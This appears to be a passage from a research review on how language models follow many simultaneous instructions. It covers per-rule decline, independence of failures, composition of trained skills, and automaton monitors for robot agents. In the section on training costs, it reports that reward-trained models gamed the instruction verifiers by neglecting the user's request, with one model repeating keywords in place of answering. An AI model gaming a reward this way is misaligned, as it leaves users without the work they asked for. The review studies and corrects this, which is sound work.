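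How long a model must keep following instructions can matter more than how many there are. In AdvancedIF, GPT-5 met every criterion for 87% of single prompts, which had 7.4 criteria on average. It did so for only 74% of conversations in which the instructions came from earlier turns, even though these averaged fewer criteria (6.1). The two sets contain different requests, so the comparison isn't exact.

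The MMMT-IF test provides more direct evidence because it changes where the rules appear but not what they require. In conversations of up to 20 turns about images, the average per-rule rate of three models fell from 81% to 64%, as Kutomanov recounts. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised the rate by 22 points on average. Evidently, the models could follow many of the rules they had been breaking but failed to retrieve them from earlier in the conversation.

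## Whether failures are independent or rules interfere

Two things could explain why language models rarely follow every rule in a long list. One is accumulation, in which each rule adds its own chance of failure, so a longer list makes at least one failure more likely even if no rule affects another. The other is interference, in which the presence of one rule makes the model worse at following another.

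If failures were independent, the compliance rate for each rule would stay the same as the number of rules k grows, the order of the rules wouldn't matter, and the rate of following all k rules would equal the product of the single-rule rates. If rules interfere, the per-rule rate falls as rules are added. This may happen whichever rules are added (a load effect), or only when particular rules are combined.

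Two rules can interfere with each other even when failures to follow them are statistically independent. Suppose a model follows a word limit and a bullet-point rule 80% of the time each when they appear with other rules, but only 60% of the time each when they appear together. If its failures on the two are independent, it follows both in 36% of trials, instead of the 64% expected if it still followed each 80% of the time. Failures can also be correlated without interference. An answer that stops halfway may fail five rules at once although none of them made the others harder to follow.

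### The case for accumulation

The most detailed argument for accumulation comes from Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which tested fifteen models on prompts with one to twelve rules from a pool of 36 types. The settings within each rule, such as a target of 40 to 60 words, came from the same ranges however many rules a prompt had, and each prompt listed its rules in random order.

Averaged over the models, the per-rule rate with k rules was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each added rule cut it by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. Full compliance fell much faster, from 71% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. It was below 50% by seven rules for GPT-5.5, the best model, and by three for twelve of the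 fifteen models.

| Model | Per-rule rate, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 12 | Full compliance first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 rules |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 60% | 30% | 18% | 4 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 28% | 12% | 12% | 3 rules |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 rules |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 17% | 15% | 12% | 1 rule |

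To find out whether rules interfere, Vasileva measured the correlation φ between the outcomes of pairs of rules. It is 0 if the two outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the rules always pass or fail together. Across 601 pairs the mean was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. A negative correlation would suggest that following one rule came at the expense of the other, but only one pair was below −0.05.

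The highest correlations, about 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text, such as an acrostic and an exact sentence count. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, that full compliance drops sharply because they add up, and that only better compliance with individual rules can prevent this drop.

### What the correlations leave out

The rate of following each rule fell from about 71% with one rule to 29% with twelve. An accumulation of independent failures can't explain that fall, because it would leave each rule's failure rate unchanged. GPT-5.5 followed 98.4% of rules given alone. If it kept that rate with eight rules and failures were independent, it would follow all eight 88% of the time. Its per-rule rate with eight rules was 80.2%, which lowers the expected figure to 17%. Most of its decline is therefore a load effect, meaning that it follows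 individual rules less often when given more of them.

The correlations can't rule out interference between particular rules either. They show whether two rules fail in the same answers, not whether one fails more often when the other is in the prompt. Testing that would require comparing a rule's compliance rate in prompts with and without the other rule, at the same k.

The shape of the full-compliance curve is also weaker evidence than it seems. Vasileva argues that independent failures should produce an exponential decline, and the data fit one well. But independence implies an exponential decline only if the per-rule rate is constant. If that rate falls by 8% with each added rule, independent failures would give a full-compliance rate of (0.72 × 0.922^(k−1))^k for k rules, which falls faster than any exponential. For eight rules, this formula gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed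 5.7%.

Part of this gap comes from averaging strong and weak models before multiplying. The table shows how the prediction for eight rules changes with the assumptions. The calculations are approximate because they don't account for differences in difficulty between rules.

| Assumption | Full compliance, k = 8 |
|---|---|
| all models have the average per-rule rate (40.7%), failures independent | 0.08% |
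| each model has its own per-rule rate at k = 8, failures independent | 1.5% |
| the same, but every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| observed | 5.7% |
| each model keeps its single-rule rate, failures independent | 15% |

The third row uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for outcomes that are all equally correlated. A correlation of only 0.067 nearly doubles the prediction, because it applies to all 28 pairs of the eight rules.

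Failures that affect the whole answer, such as refusals and missing answer tags, probably explain much of what remains. Suppose a model has such a failure in 65% of its answers and, in the rest, follows each rule independently 86% of the time. Overall, it follows each rule 30% of the time, the same rate as Gemini 3.1 Pro at eight rules. The product rule predicts that it will almost never follow all eight, but it would in about 10% of trials. Vasileva gives a similar explanation for Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which often left out the tags. The mean correlation understates such cases because it uses the median across models for each pair of rules.

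Failures also cluster in GPT-5.5, the best model. Its per-rule compliance rate with six rules was 85.8%, which would give a full-compliance rate of 40% if failures were independent. The actual full-compliance rate was at least 50%, because it first fell below 50% at seven rules.

Vasileva also compares full compliance with the rate predicted if rules failed independently. Full compliance exceeds the prediction by 26 percentage points with one rule but by only 1 point with twelve, which Vasileva takes as evidence that models approach independence under heavy load. However, with a single rule, full compliance is the same as the per-rule rate, so the gap should be zero. The prediction for one rule must have been about 44%, close to the average per-rule rate over all prompts (42.8%). The baseline therefore seems to use rates pooled over all list lengths, which are too low for short lists and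 too high for long ones. The gap also shrinks because both numbers approach zero, and with twelve rules actual compliance is still about three times the prediction.

Near-independence may also be specific to text. In a version of the test with 30 rule types and 14 models, Vasileva found an even lower mean correlation of 0.017. But when models that process images had to select items from a scene according to several rules, the correlation was 0.89. A model that misperceives the scene is likely to get every rule wrong.

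### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva also tried three ways of improving compliance, each on three models:

- **Planning.** Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same output limit. The share of the per-rule rate that survived each added rule was 95% either way.
- **Self-correction.** When models checked and revised their own answers, full compliance rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus.
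- **Retries.** Five attempts, with success if any one of them followed every rule, raised full compliance by at most 22 to 24 points.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. By this formula, the retries should have added 51 to 54 points. They added less than half of that because models tended to fail the same prompts again, although their five answers almost always differed. A model might fail a prompt every time because the prompt contains one rule it can hardly ever follow, or because the rules are hard to combine. The retry results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

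In the control for the planning test, which raised the output limit without adding planning, DeepSeek kept 88% of its per-rule rate with each added rule, up from 73%. So part of its apparent difficulty with many rules came from running out of space to finish the answer.

### Rules that cannot conflict

Kutomanov points out another problem with using rules about a shared text to measure load. Each new rule narrows the set of acceptable texts, so the task itself becomes harder. If compliance falls, the model may have reached a limit on how many rules it can follow at once, or the task may be harder because fewer texts satisfy all the rules.

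In Kutomanov's word-replacement rules, such as "lake -> stone", no word appears in two rules, so following one never changes what another requires. Any decline in performance as the list grows must therefore come from the model rather than from conflicts between rules.

The results are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct replacement. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.43. Starting from 95%, one doubling would reduce its accuracy to about 92.5%. This is a load effect in its purest form, since the rules have nothing to do with each other. It is also fairly small compared with the effects of other changes:

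| Change | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|
| from 1 rule to between 65 and 128 | about −2.8 |
| from a few words needing replacement to all of them | −9.4 |
| each doubling of the distance from the start of the answer, once the decline sets in | −2.7 |

When GPT-4o mini had eight rules and a text with only eight different words, it had to replace every word and got about half of the replacements right. With the same number of rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of the replacements right, even though the text was longer. The estimated limit of about 37 rules at 95% accuracy therefore applies only when the rest of the task is as easy as possible.

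Even here, failures were not statistically independent. In 995 of 2,958 requests, the model lost its place by skipping lines, merging them or stopping early, and every later replacement counted as wrong. Longer texts and more frequent replacements made this more likely, but the number of rules had no such effect when text length and replacement frequency were held constant. Counting only perfect answers would not have separated this problem from the difficulty of applying many rules.

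The study covers only one model, and its estimates assume that the effects of these factors are mostly additive on the log-odds scale. It shows that unrelated rules can interfere, but not how much they interfere in newer models.

### The order of the rules

Kutomanov also shuffled the lists to separate the effect of a rule's position from the difficulty of its words. GPT-4o mini applied the first eight rules about equally well, but its log-odds of applying a rule correctly were 1.05 lower in positions 65 to 128 than in the first position. It applied the last rules worst, although they were closest to the text. Kutomanov suggests that earlier rules interfere with later ones, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

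Kutomanov describes a study by Li and colleagues in which models had to include 3 to 20 given words in a text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often included the words given early, while two small Llama models more often included those given late.

Vasileva found that a rule's position had almost no effect on compliance in lists of at most twelve rules. The correlation between position and compliance averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and its sign varied with k. This fits with Kutomanov's finding that the first eight positions hardly differ.

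Order can still matter in short lists. According to Vasileva, Zeng and colleagues found that reordering the constraints in a prompt can change performance by up to 25%, and Kutomanov adds that models did best when the hard constraints came first. In a random order, hard and easy rules are equally likely to come first, so a benefit from putting hard rules first would not show up as an effect of position.

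### Rules alongside another task

A model usually has to follow rules while doing another task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) took 90 IFEval prompts, each with a writing task and a formatting rule, and added a second task, such as a trivia question, a news summary or up to five arithmetic problems. Programs then checked whether the answer followed the rule.

o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed 86–89% of the rules without the second task and 67–72% with five arithmetic problems. Compliance did not fall steadily, since DeepSeek followed 79% of the rules with one problem and 84% with three.

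Mittal attributes the decline to forgetting, likening it to the way busy people forget things they meant to do. But many failures look more like uncertainty about what the rule covers. One prompt asked for a rap song ending in "Peace!" with nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which broke the rule. In 169 of the 187 failures that Mittal examined by hand, the model followed the rule in one part of the answer but not in another.

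The study's remedy has the same problem. Prompts that highlighted the rule and repeated a reminder at the end brought compliance to 90–100%, but they also dropped the original writing task, so the model had only one task the rule could apply to. When a later experiment added or removed only the reminder, the reminder raised full compliance by just 2 to 6 points on average.

That experiment combined up to five rules with up to three arithmetic problems. The table shows full compliance, based on about 20 prompts per cell.

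| Model | 1 rule, no arithmetic | 5 rules, no arithmetic | 1 rule, 3 problems | 5 rules, 3 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 55% | 97% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 75% |

Three arithmetic problems made no difference to Llama's compliance with one rule but lowered its compliance with five rules by 20 points, so a single rule is a poor test of load.

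Mittal also tested four specific pairs of rules, which is a more direct test of interference than a correlation between failures. All three models scored 15 to 22 points lower on the pair combining a word limit with an exact number of bullet points than on the average pair. The other three pairs showed no consistent disadvantage.

The two rules may simply be harder than average, though. Multiplying the rates at which each model followed them in the combined-rule prompts gives a rough prediction for the pair:

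| Model | Average pair | Product for word limit and bullets | Observed for word limit and bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92% | 72% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 65% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 93% | 80% |

The difficulty of the separate rules can explain the whole shortfall for o4-mini but very little of it for Llama, where interference between the two rules is more plausible. The products of the separate rates may be too low, because some of the rates come from prompts with five rules. If so, interference would be stronger than the table suggests. The arithmetic in the task may also contribute to the shortfall, since a worked solution uses up words and often takes the form of a list.

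Formatting rules can also hurt performance on the task they accompany. On single arithmetic problems, accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points lower with a formatting rule than without one. Mittal highlights a much larger drop in accuracy for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but the first figure is for one problem without a formatting rule and the second is for three problems with a formatting rule.

### Which rules suffer most

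Vasileva found that rules about the structure of a text, such as its number of sentences or paragraphs, lost compliance twice as fast as rules about particular words and letters. The difference isn't just a matter of initial difficulty. Models followed all the rules in this table at least 86% of the time when they came alone:

| Rule | Alone | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
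| use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| include given words | 98% | 80% |
| write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| put a minimum number of words in every sentence | 98% | 53% |
| write an exact number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |
| start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

Mittal found a similar pattern. Even in prompts that combined several rules, models never broke a ban on commas and almost never used a forbidden word. DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points when the prompt also included one arithmetic problem, although this figure comes from six prompts.

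Both papers explain the pattern by what a model has to keep track of. A ban applies equally to every word, whereas a sentence count requires the model to track its progress, and a closing phrase requires it to act at the right moment much later. Vasileva supports this with the gap between partial credit and full success. For example, a text with 48 words instead of 50 gets most of the credit but fails the rule. Rules with a large gap, which models seem to understand but can't follow throughout, tended to lose compliance faster (a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the slope of compliance). But the gap also depends on how each program awards partial credit, so it isn't a pure measure of tracking.

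The ban on a letter doesn't fit the explanation well. It has one of the largest gaps, but models followed it about as often in long lists (45% with eight or more rules) as alone (47%). When they broke it, they usually did so in the first fifth of the answer, which suggests they failed to avoid the letter from the start rather than losing track of the rule later. A ban is also easier to follow if the model would be unlikely to use the banned item anyway. Most essays would not contain a given forbidden word, but nearly all would contain a common letter.

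The size of the automaton needed to check a rule does not predict how often language models follow it. In the automata used for formula-following agents, any number of prohibitions can share two states, while goals that can be achieved in any order require a state for every combination of completed goals. Ignoring the states needed to recognise a word or the end of a sentence, an automaton that checks for three required words in any order therefore needs eight states. An automaton that checks for exactly six sentences also needs eight: one for each count from zero to six and one for "too many". Yet models followed the required-words rule in 80% of cases and the sentence-count rule in 54%.

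A rule that requires a certain word stays satisfied once the word is in the text, but an extra sentence written to satisfy another rule can break a rule that requires an exact count.

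## New combinations of rules in language models

When a language model breaks one of six rules, it may never have been trained on that combination. Researchers can rarely check this, because the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, but counting the possible combinations gives a partial answer. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on 54 types of rule, using at most about 100,000 prompts with up to six rules each. The training covered at most 0.4% of the 25.8 million possible sets of six types, so almost any such set would have been new to these models.

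Smaller combinations of rules from such a set would appear in training more often than the full set. The table shows how often a given set of each size would appear on average if all 100,000 training prompts had six rules, drawn at random and without regard to contradictions.

| Size of set | Possible sets | Average appearances in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,431 | 1,048 |
| 3 | 24,804 | 81 |
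| 4 | 316,251 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 3,162,510 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 25,827,165 | 0.004 |

A set of six rules can therefore be new to a model that has already practised every pair in it about a thousand times. Testing the model on such a set resembles SCAN's random split, which networks passed easily. It provides little evidence of how the model would handle two rules it has never had to follow together.

### Rules left out of training

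Pyatkin and colleagues mainly studied new rules, not new combinations of old ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 types of rule that do not appear in IFEval, each with its own verifier. Most of its 300 prompts add one or two of these rules to an unreleased request from a real chat. One rule requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires two statements for every question.

In 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. But the researchers also chose IFBench's new rules to be challenging, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. For example, one rule requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which would be hard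 even with practice.

They then trained several small models by reinforcement learning. The training prompts used IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, and a list of conflicts kept contradictory rules apart. Verifiers checked each answer, and the reward was a weighted sum over its rules, so an answer could earn partial credit. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3, in per cent:

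| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench rules about counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench rules about format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench rules about words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench rules about sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The paper's introduction reports an IFBench gain from 28.9 to 45.9, but according to its tables, these scores come from different models. The 28.9 is the score of the finished Tülu model, although the training started from an earlier version, and the 45.9 is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

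The gain is large, but some of the test rules closely resemble training rules. Both lists include a rule that a given keyword must appear at a specified position in a specified sentence. One training rule requires one keyword to appear once and a second keyword twice, and a test rule extends this to four keywords. A model that improves on these test rules has not necessarily learned to follow unfamiliar ones.

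### Other kinds of novelty in the same study

Three further experiments varied the training data. In the first, models trained on up to five or six rules per prompt did better on both benchmarks than models trained on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three rules and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on large sets of rules evidently helps models follow small ones. A test of productivity would train models on small sets and test them on large ones.

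The second experiment tested known rules with new values. For example, training used sentence limits between 20 and 40, and the test used limits between 1 and 20. Models trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. The models may have learned little from the high limits, because an ordinary answer of ten sentences stays under a limit of 30 without any counting.

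In the third, Pyatkin and colleagues removed one category of IFEval rules at a time from training. Removing the rules about length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing those about letter case or format barely changed it. Tülu may have had less to learn about case and format, because before any of this training it already followed 83% of the case rules and 94% of the format rules, compared with 69% of the length rules. The result therefore doesn't establish that skill with the other rules transfers to case and format.

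None of these experiments withheld a particular pair of rules while training on each rule separately.

### What the training cost

After training, Tülu was worse at ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, though its results on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. In an extreme case, a prompt combined a question about a flower shop's profits with rules about keywords, length and highlighting. The model ignored the question and kept repeating the required keywords.

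*LIFT* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, points out that neither IFEval nor IFBench scores the main task, so a model can raise its score by neglecting what the user asked for. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general answer quality, Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30.0. Most of the gain on new rules had disappeared, which suggests that the gain had partly come from putting the rules ahead of the request.

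Later work tries to avoid this trade-off. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compares answers from a model trained with a corrected method, CALIF, with answers from one trained with the original method. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B, CALIF won on 229 of the 300 IFBench prompts, tied on 34 and lost on 37.

### IFBench in 2026

The scores from 2025 are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a running leaderboard, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. These newer scores are weaker evidence of how well models follow new rules than the 2025 scores were, because the rules and their verifiers have been public since 2025 and developers can train on them or on close variants.

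General ability does not explain the ranking. In a May 2026 article by Ai2, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that IFBench scores cluster by model family. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the company's overall index despite its low IFBench score. Jackson attributes this to laboratories concentrating on training for coding and tool use, which he says rarely improves precise instruction following. If he is right, models need practice with rules of this kind, and a higher score may reflect more practice rather than a better ability to generalise.

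Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on both IFBench and their own newer test, ComplexIF, and each model's ComplexIF score was only 46–67% of its IFBench score. ComplexIF uses conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, but the number of turns had no measurable effect within that range, so the scores may be lower just because the tasks are harder.

### Skills that training never combined

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing new combinations in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They asked models to write a short text on a given topic that showed k language skills at once, such as a rhetorical device and a form of logical reasoning. For two or more skills, the text could have at most k − 1 sentences. It got full marks only if GPT-4 found every skill in it and judged it coherent, on topic and short enough. The best of three attempts counted.

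They divided 101 skills into 53 literary and rhetorical skills and 48 from areas such as logic and common sense. The fine-tuning data included examples of every skill on its own, but pairs and triples only of the first 53. A pair from the other 48 was therefore a new combination of practised skills, but no larger than the combinations in training. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-13B-Chat got full marks on the 48 skills, in per cent.

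| Fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| single skills | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| single skills and pairs | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| single skills, pairs and triples | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |

Practice with pairs of *other* skills raised the score on new pairs from 43% to 75%. Better command of the single skills explains only part of this gain. Single-skill accuracy rose from 87% to 95%, so the product rule predicts a rise on pairs from 76% (0.87²) to 90%. The gap between predicted and actual scores shrank from 33 points to 15, so the model had learned something about combining skills in general.

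The model had not learned to combine many skills. With five skills, the product rule predicts 82% for the last row, but the model scored 2%. This is partly because the sentence limit forces several skills into the same sentence.

Some of the combinations may still have appeared in these models' pretraining data. To address this, Zhao and colleagues use an earlier estimate by Yu and colleagues. Excluding common skills, a random set of five skills and a topic has an 11% chance of appearing somewhere in 2 trillion tokens of text. A model that succeeds more often than that must be producing some combinations that were not in its training data. After fine-tuning that included about a thousand four-skill texts, LLaMA-2 succeeded 16% of the time and Mistral 7B 23% of the time on the literary and rhetorical skills. On the other skills and on mixed sets, their success rates stayed between 2% and 6%.

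The argument weakens as training data grow. If appearances are independent, ten times as much text would raise the 11% to about 69% (1 − 0.89¹⁰), so testing a model trained on that much text would require larger sets.

### Learning to combine by reinforcement learning

In Zhao's experiment, practice with single skills did little to help models with larger combinations. Reinforcement learning gives a similar result. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that transform a string, such as by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16" so that the model couldn't rely on anything it had read before. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. In a second stage they used only some of the functions, and they tested the model on chains of the others.

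| Second stage | Chains of two | Chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| fine-tuning on correct solutions to chains of two | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

Practice at chaining some functions helped the model chain others. It also helped with chains longer than any in training, with accuracy on chains of four rising from 1% to 15%. The training also helped with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles without the string training and 35% with it.

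Accuracy on long chains still fell further than accumulated errors would explain. A score of 64% on chains of two corresponds to 80% accuracy per function, which would give 51% on chains of three and 41% on chains of four. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the remaining mistakes concerned a single function, not the structure of the chain. The model probably became less accurate at each function as the chain grew, just as language models follow each rule less often in longer lists.

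Several studies have found that training language models on individual skills is not enough to teach them to combine those skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately, often to above 69% accuracy, usually failed on problems that required both. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on operations such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, whereas training on sequences clearly improved it and preserved or improved performance on single operations.

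Training on small combinations can help models handle larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated new structure from length. They represented each Countdown solution as a tree showing which operations feed into which. The model learned to produce tree shapes that were not in its training, but some lopsided shapes remained difficult even when they had no more levels than the easier ones.

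Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach composition from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, it produced no improvement, which the paper describes as in tension with Yuan's result. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan's model practised on chains of two, which it could sometimes solve by luck or partial skill, while the model in *Select and Improve* started with chains of three to five. If it never solved one, it received no reward to learn from.

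These results apply only indirectly to sets of rules, because a model can complete a chain one step at a time but must satisfy every rule in a conjunction with a single text. The hardest task in He and colleagues' study is somewhat closer, since the model must work out several branches and then merge the results. On that task, a model trained on single operations was nearly perfect at those operations but fell to almost zero on larger problems.

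### The same words in another order

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated systematicity with the same words in two different orders. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, built a test called Ordered CommonGen on a similar principle. The model is given four words, such as "dog", "catch", "throw" and "frisbee", and asked for a sentence that uses them in the listed order. The test includes all 24 orders of 192 sets of words, each with six wordings of the instruction, for a total of 27,648 prompts.

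They tested 36 models from 2024 or earlier. The first two columns show how often a model used all four words in the listed order, first without and then with the phrase "in the specified order" in the prompt. The third shows the share of required words the model included, in any order, when the prompt had the phrase.

| Model | Right order, no phrase | Right order, with phrase | Words included |
|---|---|---|---|
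| Llama 3.1 405B | 19% | 74% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 67% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21% | 28% | 88% |

The phrase more than tripled the large Llama models' scores, so they were clearly responding to the instruction. They almost never left out a word, but they still failed in a quarter to a third of cases. Sakai and colleagues found that models favoured certain orders and sometimes wrote the same sentence when different orders were requested. A model that ignored the requested order and always wrote the same sentence would be right once in 24 times, or about 4%.

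We would expect this preference from a model that relies on familiar patterns. Many texts describe dogs catching frisbees, and few sentences start with the frisbee and end with the dog. But unusual orders also need more complicated grammar, so they would be harder even for a system that recombines words easily. The test does not separate these two causes, and the models it used are old.

### Two readings of the evidence

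One interpretation is that language models can recombine the rules they know, and fail mainly because some rules are new to them or hard. The results for pairs of writing skills support this, as do the differences within IFBench. Tülu initially scored 45% on IFBench's counting rules and 7% on its word rules, although both kinds were supposed to be new. If novelty were the main obstacle, the two scores should have been closer.

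The other reading is that broad training hides the lack of a general ability to combine rules. A model that has practised a thousand examples of every pair can follow those pairs without this ability. The steep losses on larger sets of skills and the preference for certain word orders fit this reading, but difficulty alone might also explain either result. The accurate forecasts by Harada and colleagues for unseen sets of rules do not settle the question either, because those sets were new to the forecasting method but not necessarily to the language models.

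For pairs, the first reading has better support, since practice with some pairs clearly improved performance on others. However, the improvement was incomplete, and the models had already practised combining skills. The failures after single-skill training show that models have to learn composition, but not that they can then apply it only to familiar combinations.

An experiment could separate the readings by withholding pairs of rules. Researchers would train one model on all 54 rule types but leave out a tenth of the 1,431 possible pairs, such as an exact word count with a banned letter. They would train a second model on those pairs and withhold a different tenth. Only one of the two models would have trained on each withheld pair, so the pair's difficulty would cancel out of the comparison. Enough training data would remain, because about a fifth of random six-rule sets contain none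 of the withheld pairs (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). That leaves some 20,000 of 100,000 prompts and about 240 examples of each remaining pair.

If models recombine rules they know, they should follow a pair of rules almost equally well whether or not they trained on that pair. If they depend on which pairs training covered, they should do worse on pairs withheld from training, and the gap should widen as researchers withhold a larger share.

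A model may still have seen a withheld pair of rules during pretraining. To check, researchers could use a model with published training data, such as Ai2's OLMo, and search the data for texts that combine the two rules. They could also build the whole training set themselves. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did this for chains of symbol replacements in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a Transformer on examples of the basic steps, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. According to a workshop version of the study, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the model learned to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With the same control over training data, researchers could test rules that a single text must follow at the same time.

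## Formal and ordinary-language rules on the same task

SemLTL followed eight temporal rules in a grid world, while most language models break at least one of eight writing rules. This is weak evidence about whether rules are easier to follow as formulas than in English, because the tasks share little besides the number of rules. A direct test would use one task and state the same rules once in English and once as formulas. Few studies do this, and most of those also change whether the model or a program tracks compliance.

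### From a sentence to a permitted action

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a complete pipeline from an English request to a controller for a vehicle. For the warehouse robot, such a pipeline would work like this:

1. A language model translates the operator's request into F *delivered* ∧ G ¬*red* ∧ (¬*delivered* U *blue*).
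2. A program turns the formula back into stiff but exact English, and the operator confirms it.
3. Another program builds the formula's automaton.
4. The automaton's current state determines the permitted actions. Before visiting blue, the robot may neither enter the red zone nor deliver the crate. Afterwards, only the red zone is off limits.

No single action can break an "eventually" rule such as F *delivered*, so these rules need a further check. The monitor in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), designed for robots controlled by a language model, lets the robot stop only when the automaton is in an accepting state. In one demonstration, the robot tried to stop after putting a book on a shelf, although the rules required it to then visit the television. The monitor blocked the attempt, and the robot carried on.

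This monitor encodes the rules but not the building's layout, so it could let the robot into a room whose only exit leads through the red zone. Bayat and colleagues avoid such traps by combining the automaton with a finite map of the vehicle's possible moves and searching for situations from which the vehicle can guarantee success. Their program found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requests that it supported, and all of these controllers satisfied their formulas.

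### Household rules in a prompt or an automaton

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. GPT-4 controlled a simulated household robot under one to five rules, such as "Don't go to kitchen before bathroom". One version of the agent had the rules in its prompt. The other had a monitor that blocked any action that broke the same rules, written as formulas, then explained the problem in English and asked GPT-4 for another action. The table shows how often the robot completed its task and how often it followed every rule, averaged over the different numbers of rules.

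| Agent | Room rules: task / all rules | Household rules: task / all rules |
|---|---|---|
| no rules given | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% |
| rules in the prompt | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% |
| rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% / 54% | 96% / 62% |
| formulas, unchecked | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% |
| formulas, checked by experts | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

Rewording the English to match the verified formulas made little difference, so ambiguity was probably not the main problem. The robot completed fewer tasks with unverified formulas, because a mistranslated rule can forbid an action that the task requires.

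They then tested up to ten rules on a real robot. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 followed all of them in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules and in no runs with more than five. With checked formulas, it always followed them. These figures come from only two tasks, each run twice.

The design almost guarantees the perfect compliance, because the monitor blocks every violation it detects and gets the location of everything from the simulator. Blocking violations hardly ever stopped the robot from completing its task, which is a more informative result. The comparison also favours the formulas, because only the agent that used them got error messages and another try. Feedback alone could explain part of the gap, since it led Claude Opus 4.6 to correct most of its violations in the CCTU benchmark.

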